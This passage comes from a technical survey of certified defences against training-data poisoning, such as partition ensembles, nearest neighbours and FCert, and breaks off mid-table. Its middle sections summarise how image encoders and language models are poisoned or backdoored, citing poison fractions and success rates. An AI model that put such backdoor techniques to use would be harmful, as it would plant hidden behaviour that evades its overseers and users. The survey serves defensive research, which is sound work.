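The proof does not limit how many votes a single altered image can change, though in practice it may change few or none. Attackers can exploit unlabelled data, as *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) showed by poisoning 0.1% of the training data for FixMatch on CIFAR-10. *Abstract Gradient Training* also relies on trusted inputs, because it compresses the MNIST images with a method fitted to the whole training set.

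The gap between SS-DPA and DPA in the table therefore reflects both a better base learner and a weaker attacker. The units also differ, since DPA's certificates count insertions and deletions, but the medians can be compared directly for label flips alone. Levine and Feizi's hash for DPA uses only pixel values, so relabelling an image leaves it in the same partition and changes at most one vote. DPA's best CIFAR-10 median of 9 therefore also covers nine label flips, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. Only DPA's guarantee still holds if the attacker can insert images.

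## Features pretrained on outside data

SS-DPA fails against an attacker who can alter images because its feature extractor learns from the images under attack. Poisoning the task's training set cannot change a network trained earlier on other images, so the defender can use that network's features and still certify against general poisoning.

Jia and colleagues tested pretrained features with bagging in 2020. They computed features for the CIFAR-10 images using Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They then trained 1,000 base models on these features, each with 100 examples drawn at random with replacement. Their default base models for CIFAR-10 were 20-layer networks trained from random weights on 500 images each. They call the increase in certified accuracy significant, but they show it only in a graph and give no numbers.

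Features pretrained on outside data could plausibly make base models much more accurate. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's base models averaged 76% accuracy with self-supervised features and 50 labels, compared with 35% when trained from scratch on 200 images.

### How the subsample size enters the certificate

Suppose an attacker alters r of the N training examples. Each of a base model's n draws misses the altered examples with probability 1 − r/N, so the whole subsample misses them with probability (1 − r/N)^n. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − (1 − r/N)^n of the votes. In the worst case these votes all move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by twice that share. The prediction stands as long as

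2 × (1 − (1 − r/N)^n) < Δ.

The largest whole number r that satisfies this is the certificate:

r = ⌈N × (1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/n)) − 1⌉.

Jia and colleagues proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the base learner.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 base models classify a test image as a ship and 100 classify it as a truck. The observed margin is 0.70, but the certificate uses a cautious estimate. Jia and colleagues want their 99.9% confidence to hold for all 10,000 test images at once, so they allow only a one in 100 million chance that each estimated vote share is wrong. This lowers the ship share to about 0.72 and raises the truck share to about 0.16, so Δ = 0.56. With N = 50,000 and n = 100, the formula gives 50,000 × (1 − (1 − 0.56/2)^(1/100)) − 1 = 162.98, which rounds up to 163 altered images.

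With n = 500, the same votes would certify only 32, and even a unanimous vote could certify no more than 65, compared with 327 at n = 100. Good features help by making the smaller subsample usable.

The number of images an attacker can change without breaking the guarantee also depends on the type of attack. For the same votes, the corresponding formulas give a limit of 222 images if the attacker can only insert them and 408 if the attacker can only delete them, because deletion puts nothing new into a subsample.

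DPA with 100 images per partition would have 500 base models. A margin of 0.70 would then certify 175 insertions or deletions, or 87 altered images, since each alteration counts as one deletion and one insertion. Bagging certifies nearly twice as many altered images, 163, but it has a small chance of error and uses twice as many models.

### What the guarantee covers

The certificate covers only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and their labels, not the ImageNet images used to train Inception-v3, its training procedure, or the weights file that the defender downloads. Jia and colleagues explicitly assume that the pretrained classifier is not poisoned.

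The proof requires only that the attacker cannot alter the network by changing the task's training set. The defender therefore must not choose the network by its accuracy on that training set, a restriction that also applies to SS-DPA's extractor.

The proof would hold even if the fixed network had a backdoor, but the guarantee would then offer little protection. If the backdoor gave any image with a certain patch the features of a truck, nearly all the base models would vote "truck", because they all receive the same features. The attacker's label would then get a certificate close to the maximum of 327. Certified accuracy would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary test images don't contain the patch.

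If the attacker can also add a single image to the pretraining data, the combined certificate is zero, for the same reason as in SS-DPA.

### Does overlap with the benchmark flatter the result?

Jia and colleagues tested transfer only on CIFAR-10, which is a favourable test for ImageNet features. Its ten classes are common animals and vehicles, and ImageNet has many finer classes of the same kind, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Inception-v3 had already learned from over a million labelled images to make distinctions much like those the base models need. With only the 100 CIFAR-10 images counted, the base learner looks more data-efficient than it would on a task with unfamiliar classes, such as telling apart types of tissue under a microscope.

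The same image can also appear in both the pretraining data and the test set, which would raise accuracy too. Developers can filter out such copies, but the data sets may still resemble each other. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the developers of DINOv2, a widely used image network, assembled its training data. They started from curated collections that included ImageNet, searched 1.2 billion web images for similar ones and kept 142 million. They removed images that overlapped with test sets, but had chosen the rest partly for their similarity to ImageNet.

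Neither kind of overlap invalidates a certificate, since each certified prediction still withstands the stated number of changes to the task's training set. However, the certified accuracy may not carry over to other tasks.

Overlap with the task's *training* images is more serious. If an attacker posts an image online and it ends up in both the pretraining data and the task's training set, the attack can also affect the pretrained network. A defender can rule this out by using weights published before anyone began collecting the task's data.

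### How few poisoned examples pretraining can take

People labelled ImageNet's images, but many newer networks learn from web data that nobody has reviewed. For example, OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar features.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked smaller networks of the same design. To make a network misclassify one chosen image, they added copies of it to the training data with captions that described something else. To plant a backdoor, they put a small patch on many different images and gave them all captions for the same class. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) introduced a backdoor attack that works on more classes.

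Attackers can also poison the unlabelled data used by semi-supervised methods such as FixMatch, which train a network on its own guessed labels. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* describes an attack that inserts a chain of blended images between a correctly labelled example and the attacker's target. The network labels the first image in the chain correctly, gives its neighbour the same label, and continues along the chain until it gives the target the wrong label. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted backdoors through unlabelled data without knowing how the victim would train.

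| Attack | Goal | Poisoned share of the data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | One chosen image | 0.0001% (3 of 3 million) | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | Backdoor | 0.01% (300 of 3 million) | 50% |
| *CorruptEncoder* | Backdoor | 0.1% (500 of 500,000) | 57% to 98%, depending on the class |
| *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset* | One chosen image | 0.1% of unlabelled images | 67% on average |
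| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Backdoor | 0.2% of unlabelled images | Over 80% |

If the features come from a network like the ones Carlini and Terzis attacked, three poisoned images in the pretraining data could still cause the classifier to mislabel a test image that is certified against 163 altered training images.

Training on clean data for the task does not reliably remove the effects of poisoned pretraining. Carlini and Terzis used 50,000 ImageNet images to train linear classifiers on a poisoned network's features, which is similar to training a base model on frozen features. The attack on a single image worked against these classifiers whenever it worked against the network used directly, but backdoors carried over less consistently.

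A fixed number of poisoned examples can remain effective as the pretraining set grows. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the set grew beyond a million. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tested, although 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

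Partitioning defences depend on data-efficient learners, but some of these learners are easily poisoned through unlabelled data. Attacks succeeded over 80% of the time against the three most accurate semi-supervised methods but rarely against four older ones, probably because the more accurate methods learn more from the unlabelled images, including the poisoned ones. Having few labels can also increase vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, five of eight attacks on MixMatch succeeded with 40 labels and only one of eight with 4,000, although FixMatch was equally vulnerable with either number.

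Testing a downloaded network on ordinary inputs is unlikely to expose a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) compared poisoned language models with clean ones through several later stages of training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed as well as the clean ones and almost never produced the malicious output.

An attacker who distributes a network can also tamper with its weights directly. Frozen features used to be the easier target. One earlier attack succeeded 99% of the time when the victim left part of the network frozen and never when the victim fine-tuned every layer. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, showed that full fine-tuning is no longer safe. Their backdoor is dormant in the published network and activates after the victim fine-tunes it on clean data, with success rates of up to 97%. The attacker needs a rough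 idea of the victim's task. Of the seven defences they tried, six could not reliably remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy, and the seventh works only on CLIP models.

### Trusted sources and what they cost

Defenders don't have to use unreviewed web data. The Inception-v3 experiment used ImageNet, and human review makes an attack harder. According to Carlini and Terzis, earlier attacks that kept the labels correct had to poison about 1% of a supervised training set on average, which for ImageNet would be nearly 13,000 images. But that figure comes from known attacks, and a better attack might need fewer.

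Curation is expensive, and it limits what a network can learn. Carlini and Terzis cite an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, which covers only 1,000 kinds of object. They also note that CLIP performs better than ImageNet classifiers when test images differ from the training data. A defender who pretrains only on curated data may therefore get weaker features, particularly for tasks unlike ImageNet. Reviewing web data by hand would remove its main advantage, its low cost.

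Researchers often assume that their data is clean. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a defence against poisoned captions, uses a copy of Conceptual Captions downloaded in January 2022 for its experiments. The paper acknowledges that poisoning such data sets is practical but assumes that this copy is clean.

Defences for the pretraining stage also tend to need trusted data. In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) found that the available defences against their attack either made the network less useful or required a large clean pretraining set. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that many defences need the original pretraining data, which users of someone else's network often cannot get.

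*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by comparing a suspect network with several trusted ones. Separately trained networks tend to agree on which images are similar, so a test image on which the suspect network disagrees with the others may carry a trigger. The method detected backdoors from more than ten attacks, but it assumes that the reference networks are clean, and its theoretical guarantee does not cover every attack.

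A defender could apply a similar idea to the vote, for example by having five pretrained networks each supply features to a different fifth of the base models. One compromised network could then change at most a fifth of the votes and narrow the winning margin by at most 40% of the votes, so predictions with a larger margin would not change. This works only if the networks have independent origins, because one attack could compromise all the networks that learned from the same web pages.

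Partitioning the pretraining data as well would extend the proof to cover pretraining, but it would again leave each model with too little data. If 500 base models each had their own extractor, trained on a separate part of ImageNet, each extractor would learn from about 2,600 images, fewer than three per class.

### Partitioned fine-tuning of language models

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker extended DPA to language models, for which pretraining is hard to avoid. Each base model starts from the same pretrained network and is fine-tuned on one partition. The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data.

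In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained a model with one billion parameters to call software tools, such as a payment service, in response to a user's request. They split the 50,000 training examples, which covered 150 tools, into 500 partitions of 100, the same N and n as in the bagging experiment. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

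They certified what they call validity, meaning an attacker cannot make the ensemble produce a particular unwanted output. (The stricter property, stability, means the output cannot change at all.) They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's own as unwanted. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 insertions or deletions to force one of these calls. That is 0.5% of the training set and close to the maximum that 500 base models can certify.

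The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost to partitioning is unknown. The median certificate also includes requests where the ensemble chose the wrong tool. Since a third of the choices were wrong, as few as 17% of requests could have both a correct choice and a certificate at or above the median.

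Base models that all start from the same network can agree even if they have learned nothing from their training data. If fine-tuning had no effect, the base models would be identical, every vote would be unanimous and the certificates would be as large as possible. The 27-point gain in accuracy shows that fine-tuning did have an effect here, but some of the agreement probably comes from pretraining.

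Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made inference up to six times faster, because the base models could share the earlier layers, but accuracy dropped to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split a data set of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 partitions and used it to make three models more helpful and less harmful. The guarantees are much smaller with 20 base models. The table gives results for stability with plain DPA, plus one column for DPA with a run-off vote. A token is a word or word fragment.

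| Model | First token certified, 1 change | First token certified, 9 changes | Same with run-off, 9 changes | Average tokens certified, 1 change | Average tokens certified, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 62.0% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 42.4% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 6.3 | 0.5 |

Plain DPA guarantees only about the first six tokens of an answer, even against a single changed training example. Guarantees against a specific harmful answer cover more tokens, on average 20 to 25 for one change and eight or nine for nine changes.

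When Ghitu and Wicker had the base models vote on whole five-token phrases, later phrases in an answer were often more robust than earlier ones. They traced this to the models converging on stock phrases, such as standard refusals, and they think having little data per partition strengthens the effect. An uninformative answer can therefore have a large certificate.

They also poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. At the higher of two randomness settings, the attack raised the frequency of these mentions by 3 to 49 percentage points in single models and by at most 6 points in the ensembles. The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons.

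The certificates cannot explain this, because poisoned examples must have reached every partition. Voting is probably not the whole explanation either. As in Wang and Feizi's backdoor tests on ImageNet, each base model saw only a fraction of the poisoned examples, here about a twentieth, and Souly and colleagues found that attack success in fine-tuning also depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their proportion. Each base model also received only 250 training updates, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it had less opportunity to learn anything, including the trigger. Attack rates for individual base models would help separate these effects from the effect of voting, but Ghitu and Wicker do not report them.

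## Nearest-neighbour and few-shot classifiers on fixed features

Once a fixed procedure has turned images into feature vectors, a defender does not have to train base models. The training examples can vote directly, as in nearest-neighbour classification, a method from 1951. The k-nearest-neighbour version finds the m training examples closest to a test input and predicts their most common label. (Here m is the number of neighbours, because k already stands for the number of partitions.) The radius version takes a vote among all the training examples within a fixed distance of the test input.

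Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning Attacks* that both versions already provide certificates, because each training example controls only one vote.

### One training example, one vote

If an attacker alters one of the m nearest neighbours, its vote can move from the winning class to the runner-up, but the other m − 1 votes stay the same. If the attacker alters a distant example so that it lands next to the test input, it pushes out one neighbour, which again replaces a single vote. The same is true of an insertion, and of a deletion, after which the next-nearest example moves up. With a votes for the winner and b for the runner-up, the prediction therefore withstands

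r = ⌈(a − b) / 2⌉ − 1

altered examples. (If the winner would also win a tie, the gap a − b counts as one larger.)

Suppose m = 5,000, the winner has 1,500 votes and the runner-up has 900. The margin is only 0.12, but the certificate covers 299 altered examples. A DPA ensemble with 500 base models could certify at most 125, even with a unanimous vote. The nearest-neighbour certificate is larger because there are far more voters and each altered example changes one vote instead of two.

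The proof needs a fixed rule for choosing between training examples that are equally far from the test input. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking the examples by a hash, so that poisoned examples cannot affect the order of the clean ones.

The formula can underestimate robustness because it leaves out the examples just outside the neighbourhood. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) includes them. If an attacker deletes r examples, the m nearest that remain all come from the original m + r nearest, so the defender needs to check only those. Suppose m = 5, four of the five neighbours are cats and one is a dog, and the next two examples are a cat and a dog. The formula gives a certificate of 1. But the seven nearest examples include five cats, so even if an attacker deletes two of them, cats still win by three votes to two.

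The radius version also allows a certificate for several test inputs at once. Suppose it labels one image "cat" and another "dog", each by five votes, and the attacker can alter three training examples. The attacker can move all three close to both images and give them a label that is the runner-up for both, which cuts each lead to two. Overturning both predictions would also require removing two "cat" votes and two "dog" votes. No training example has both labels, so this takes four removals, but altering three examples removes at most three. At least one prediction therefore survives, although neither is certified against three alterations by itself. Like Ooi's batch certificate for DPA, this guarantees how many predictions stay correct but not which ones.

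### The comparison with DPA

In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed method from 2005 that records the directions in which brightness changes in each small region of an image. They chose HOG because it involves no training, whereas an attacker might have poisoned a pretrained network. They measured the distance between two images by summing the absolute differences between their features.

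For a fair comparison, the methods were tuned to have similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DPA used 500 partitions, bagging used 300 images per base model, and the nearest-neighbour classifier used 5,000 neighbours. If the base models were like Levine and Feizi's, every method classified only about half of the test images correctly.

At that level of accuracy, both nearest-neighbour methods had higher certified accuracy than DPA and bagging. The radius version did best against large attacks because of joint certification. Jia and colleagues show the CIFAR-10 results as curves but give some figures for MNIST. With 1,000 poisoned training images, the radius version's certified accuracy was 33.5 points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's. Joint certification contributed 15.1 points.

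In that MNIST comparison, DPA used 2,500 partitions and could certify at most 625 altered images. Its certified accuracy at 1,000 altered images was therefore necessarily zero, so the radius version's must have been about 41%. If the attacker could only insert images, DPA's limit would be 1,250.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers also trade accuracy for robustness. With fewer neighbours or a smaller radius, clean accuracy rises, but certified accuracy falls faster as the attack grows. Choosing m is thus much like choosing the number of partitions in DPA.

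In a separate test, Jia and colleagues replaced HOG with features from CLIP, assuming that nobody had poisoned CLIP. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved considerably with the same 5,000 neighbours. With perfect features, all 5,000 neighbours would belong to the right class, and the certificate would cover about 2,500 altered images. DPA's ceiling with perfect features is also about 2,500, but it counts insertions and deletions.

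### Nearest neighbours inside DPA

These results seem to challenge the claim that DPA is close to optimal. Wang and colleagues addressed this when they proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture. They argued that nearest neighbours are a more data-efficient learner, at least when the defender accepts low clean accuracy, rather than a better defence than DPA.

To test this, they used the radius method on HOG features as DPA's base learner. Each base model takes a vote among the images in its own partition that lie within the radius of the test image. If there are none, it abstains, so partitions with nothing relevant do not add random votes. With this base learner, DPA's certified accuracy curve on CIFAR-10 was similar to those of the two nearest-neighbour methods.

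The extreme case of one training image per partition helps to explain the result. Each base model would vote for its image's label if that image was within the radius and abstain otherwise, so the ensemble would be exactly the radius method. DPA's general formula would still certify only about half as many altered images, because it assumes that each alteration makes two base models switch from the winner to the runner-up, when in fact one loses its vote and another gains one. A factor of two is compatible with the conjecture, which ignores constant factors.

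The experiment suggests that the advantage came mainly from the learner. It does not show that HOG neighbours are the best base learner in general, because a learner that reaches 50% accuracy with few examples may still be useless for reaching 90%. A defender needs better features to reach high accuracy with few examples.

### Few-shot classification

Few-shot classification starts from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data for others to adapt. The user supplies a few labelled images of each class, called support examples. A 5-way 5-shot task has five classes and five support examples per class, so its entire training set is 25 images.

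One standard method averages the feature vectors of each class's support examples to get a prototype, then assigns a test image to the class with the nearest prototype. Another, linear probing, trains a linear classifier on the features. SS-DPA used linear probing for its base models on CIFAR-10.

Both are easy to poison. A single extreme example can shift an average as far as the attacker needs. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker adds faint noise to a correctly labelled picture of, say, a cat until its features resemble those of a particular picture of a dog. The poisoned picture still looks like a cat, so checking labels does not reveal it, but it can make the classifier label the dog as a cat.

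Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) introduced FCert, which they describe as the first certified defence against data poisoning for few-shot classification. It compares classes by distance, ignoring the most extreme distances, instead of using voting.

### FCert step by step

Let s be the number of support examples per class and t the number of distances to discard at each end. For each class, FCert

1. measures the distance from the test image's features to those of each of the s support examples;
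2. sorts the distances from smallest to largest;
3. discards the t smallest and the t largest;
4. averages the remaining s − 2t.

It predicts the class with the smallest average. By default t is as large as possible, which leaves only the middle distance when s is odd.

Suppose s = 5 and t = 2. The sorted distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 for the predicted class, and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for the only other class. The predicted class has the smaller middle distance, 0.4 against 0.8. It also has the smaller mean distance, 0.46 against 0.80, but an attacker could reverse that order by replacing the closest example in the predicted class with one at a distance of 2, which raises the mean from 0.46 to 0.82. The same change raises the middle distance only from 0.4 to 0.5.

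The attacker raises the predicted class's trimmed average the most by replacing that class's r closest examples with very distant ones. Without an attack, FCert averages the distances in positions t + 1 to s − t of the sorted list, and in the worst case it averages those originally in positions t + 1 + r to s − t + r. For a rival class, the attacker lowers the average the most by replacing the r most distant examples with very close ones, which shifts the positions down by r. The prediction is safe if the highest possible average for the predicted class is below the lowest possible average for every rival.

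| Poisoned examples in each class | Highest middle distance, predicted class | Lowest middle distance, rival | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | No |

The certificate therefore covers one poisoned example per class. It cannot cover more than t per class, because an attacker who controls more than t examples of a class can make its trimmed average arbitrarily large.

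This example assumes what Wang, Zou and Jia call an individual attack, in which the attacker may replace r support examples in every class. They also consider a group attack, with r replacements in total. The best group attack poisons only the predicted class and one rival, so FCert checks every way of dividing the r replacements between them. In the example, one replacement in each class is harmless, but two in the predicted class raise its middle distance to 0.9, above the rival's 0.8. The certificate for a group attack is therefore also 1, but it covers one poisoned example in total rather than one per class.

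The attacker may change both images and labels, but each class must still have s examples after the attack. Wang, Zou and Jia consider this constraint realistic because the user decides how many examples to collect.

They also proved that FCert's certificate is as large as possible for this classifier. With one more poisoned example than the certificate allows, an attacker can always force a wrong prediction or a tie, for example by replacing some support images with copies of the most distant one in the same class. DPA's ensembles, by contrast, may withstand many more poisoned examples than DPA can certify.

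In an experiment on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, accuracy fell sharply once poisoning exceeded the defence's limit. The experiment used 15 classes with 15 support examples each and t = 5. Accuracy was 98.0% with no attack, 97.4% with two poisoned examples per class and 94.0% with four. It fell to 53.6% with six, one more than t, and to zero with eight, which is a majority of each class.

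### Accuracy with and without poisoning

Wang, Zou and Jia tested FCert on CUB200, CIFAR-FS (small photographs from 100 classes) and tieredImageNet (a subset of ImageNet), using features from both CLIP and DINOv2. The tasks had 5 classes with 5 support examples each, 10 classes with 10 each, or 15 classes with 15 each. Without poisoning, FCert was about as accurate as prototypes and linear probing. Under both kinds of attack, its certified accuracy was higher than that of DPA, bagging and nearest neighbours. It also exceeded the accuracy of prototypes and linear probing under one specific attack, even though FCert's figure holds for every attack of the same size. The ranking was the same in a test on newsgroup posts with text features from Google and OpenAI.

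Raising t in FCert increased certified accuracy and left clean accuracy about the same. Partitioning has no setting that does this. Whatever the value of t, FCert uses all the support examples to find the middle distances. With good features, most images of the right class lie close to the test image, so the middle distance is nearly as informative as the average.

In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, a second group (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared FCert, DPA and nearest neighbours with their own method, LeFCert, which also uses the class names. They used CLIP features, five classes and ten support examples per class. The table gives their exact figures for certified accuracy, with the attack size counted over all classes together.

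| Data set | Poisoned examples | Nearest neighbours | DPA | FCert | LeFCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0 | 80% | 88% | 88% | 98% |
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 76% | 86% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-FS | 3 | 48% | 60% | 72% | 96% |
| tieredImageNet | 0 | 82% | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 76% | 82% | 88% | 96% |
| tieredImageNet | 3 | 56% | 66% | 70% | 92% |
| CUB200 | 0 | 86% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
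| CUB200 | 1 | 78% | 92% | 88% | 94% |
| CUB200 | 3 | 46% | 66% | 66% | 84% |

With five poisoned examples, half of one class, all four methods have a certified accuracy of zero.

FCert's lead over DPA is much less clear here than in the original experiments. With three poisoned examples, the lead is 12 points on CIFAR-FS, four on tieredImageNet and zero on CUB200. With one, DPA is ahead on two of the three data sets. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so one image changes it by two points, and most of these differences could be due to chance. The table does show that DPA works well with good features, even with only 50 training images. It certifies 60% to 66% of the test images against the poisoning of 6% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's median certificate covered the poisoning of 0.018% of the training data.

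Trimming can also reduce accuracy when features are weaker. Lai and colleagues ran the same comparison on CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers in six subject areas, using features from a foundation model for graphs. Without poisoning, DPA was 65% accurate, nearest neighbours 59% and FCert 53%. FCert overtook DPA only at three poisoned examples, where it certified 19% and DPA certified 16%.

### What is lost by splitting a handful of examples

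When Wang, Zou and Jia applied DPA and bagging to few-shot tasks, they used prototypes as the base learner and gave each base model an average of one support example per class. If a hash spreads 25 examples, five from each of five classes, over five partitions, a given partition has a (4/5)⁵, or 33%, chance of containing no example of the correct class. On average, about a third of the base models therefore cannot vote for the correct class, however good the features are. The chance is the same for bagging with five random draws from the 25 examples.

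A defender could avoid these gaps by putting exactly one example of each class in every partition. That would be safe as long as replacing one support example did not move the others between partitions. But each base model would still have only one picture of each class, and one unusual picture would be enough to mislead it. Voting also discards information about distance, since a base model's vote counts the same whether its chosen class is slightly or much closer than the others.

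In the worked example, suppose each of five base models has one example from each of the two classes. If the predicted class's outlier, at distance 0.9, is in the same partition as an example from the rival class at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, the base model for that partition votes for the rival class. The vote is then four to one, and two changed votes would overturn it, so DPA certifies the prediction against one poisoned example in total. FCert also certifies it against one in each class at the same time.

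Under individual attacks, this difference matters more as the number of classes grows. In a 5-way 5-shot task, one poisoned example per class makes five in total, and these could fall in five different partitions, so DPA can certify nothing. The same is true of the 10-way and 15-way tasks. Bagging cannot certify more than three altered examples out of 25. FCert assesses each class separately, so it can certify up to two poisoned examples in each class, or ten in total.

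This comparison favours FCert, because DPA's certificate must count poisoned examples in classes that play no part in the decision. The comparison is more even for group attacks, where both methods can certify at most two poisoned examples in a 5-way 5-shot task. FCert can then do better only by reaching that limit on more test images. With perfect features, DPA's ceiling is about half the number of examples in one class, which is close to this limit.

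Partitioning takes little computing time in this setting, so speed is not a reason to avoid it. On CUB200 with CLIP features, building the classifier took 7.6 milliseconds for FCert, 10.1 for DPA and 284 for bagging with 1,000 base models.

FCert's certificates cover only the support examples, so the foundation model has to be trustworthy. The conference reviewers accepted the paper but doubted whether poisoning is a realistic threat in few-shot learning. Wang, Zou and Jia acknowledge that a user who needs only 25 pictures can often take them personally or get them from a trusted source. The threat is more plausible when users download support images from the internet, since people cannot reliably spot a feature-collision attack by eye.

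FCert's proof also applies to large training sets. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, t could be as large as 2,499. However, Wang, Zou and Jia tested it with at most 15 examples per class, and their proof assumes that an attacker cannot change the number of examples in a class.

### Adding the names of the classes

Since CLIP gives matching images and text similar features, a user can classify a picture with no support examples at all, by finding which phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", has the most similar features. LeFCert combines this comparison with FCert's. Its score for each class is

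sum of the middle image distances + λ × (average of the middle label distances) × (distance from the test image to the label).

The image distances are the same as in FCert. Each label distance is between a support example and the phrase for its class. LeFCert sorts and trims both lists, then predicts the class with the lowest score. λ sets the weight of the text, and with λ = 0 the method reduces to FCert.

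An attacker can change both lists by replacing support examples but cannot change the phrase or its distance from the test image. Lai and colleagues bound each list separately, using the same shift in positions as FCert. The attack that does the most damage to one list may not be the worst for the other, so the certificate may be smaller than necessary.

The text was meant to count for more when a class's support images lie close to its label. The formula instead gives the text more weight when the images lie far from the label, because it multiplies the text term by their average distance from the label. The results were still good, and they changed little across a range of λ values above zero.

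With three poisoned examples, LeFCert certified 96% of the test images on CIFAR-FS, 92% on tieredImageNet and 84% on CUB200, 18 to 24 percentage points more than FCert. On CiteSeer it certified 49%, compared with 19% for FCert. LeFCert needs only slightly more computation than FCert. It ran ten CIFAR-FS tasks in 2.1 seconds, compared with 1.9 for FCert and 3.3 for DPA.

The comparison lacks an important baseline, a classifier that uses only the class names. Such a classifier has no support examples to poison, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy for attacks of any size. Lai and colleagues describe the accuracy of such classifiers as limited. LeFCert gives the text a large weight (λ = 25 for images), so much of its robustness may come from text that the attacker cannot change. If class names alone gave 90% accuracy on these tasks, the class-name classifier would be a better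 choice against five or more poisoned examples, where LeFCert certifies nothing. Support examples matter most when the class names are obscure or the text encoder represents them poorly.

### Weaker attackers and shared attacks

Lai and colleagues also considered an attacker who can make only small changes to the poisoned images. Their certificate for this case relies on a result from *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022). If a defender adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their features, a small change to the image can move the average only a limited distance. At the noise level Lai and colleagues chose, a change of size 0.1 moves the average by at most 0.08. Because the attacker cannot move an example's features arbitrarily far, the certificate can cover attacks on more than half of a class.

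Noise makes the images harder to recognise, so another version first cleans them with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. On tieredImageNet, this version was 96% accurate without poisoning and certified 48% of test images against seven poisoned examples. On CIFAR-FS, its clean accuracy was only 68%. It took about an hour to classify 50 tieredImageNet images, compared with five seconds for ordinary LeFCert. The defender also has to trust the diffusion model, which is one more pretrained network.

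The attack it covers is also very weak. The limit of 0.1 applies to the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker could change only about 650 of an image's roughly 150,000 values by one brightness level each.

A more useful extension assumes the same attacker but requires one poisoned support set to work against many test images. Lai and colleagues tried every division of the poisoned examples among the classes and counted how many predictions each division could overturn. With four poisoned examples, this raised LeFCert's certified accuracy from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS and from 71% to 85% on tieredImageNet. FCert's certified accuracy was 37% and 49% in the same tests, but its certificates did not account for the attacker having to use the same poisoned set against many images.

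## Certificates that look inside the base models

DPA's black-box certificate assumes that one poisoned example can change any vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) named this the unit-cost assumption in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* and argued that it is often too pessimistic.

An ensemble can predict a number by taking the median of its base models' predictions. Suppose five base models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the defender wants to guarantee that the median stays below 5.4. Four predictions are below that limit and only three need to be, so an attacker has to push two of the four above it. Under the unit-cost assumption, one poisoned example is enough to move a model, so the attack takes two and the certificate is 1. If moving the four models actually takes 3, 4, 5 and 6 poisoned examples, the attacker needs at least 3 + 4 = 7,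 and the certificate is 6.

It is hard to work out how much poisoning each base model can withstand. Few kinds of model have a proven limit on the effect of inserted examples, so Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their method against attackers who can only delete examples.

### EnsembleCert

Mohgaonkar and colleagues presented EnsembleCert in April 2026. They describe it as the first white-box framework for partition ensembles, although Hammoudeh and Lowd had already weighted votes in this way for numerical predictions and two-class tasks. EnsembleCert extends the idea to any number of classes, and its experiments cover label flipping.

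For each test input, the certificate needs the number of labels an attacker must flip in each partition to make that partition's base model vote for each class. The following example has three partitions. "Cat" has the smallest class index, so it wins ties.

| Base model | Vote | Flips needed for a "dog" vote | Flips needed for a "truck" vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | Cat | 9 | 10 |
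| 3 | Dog | 0 | 6 |

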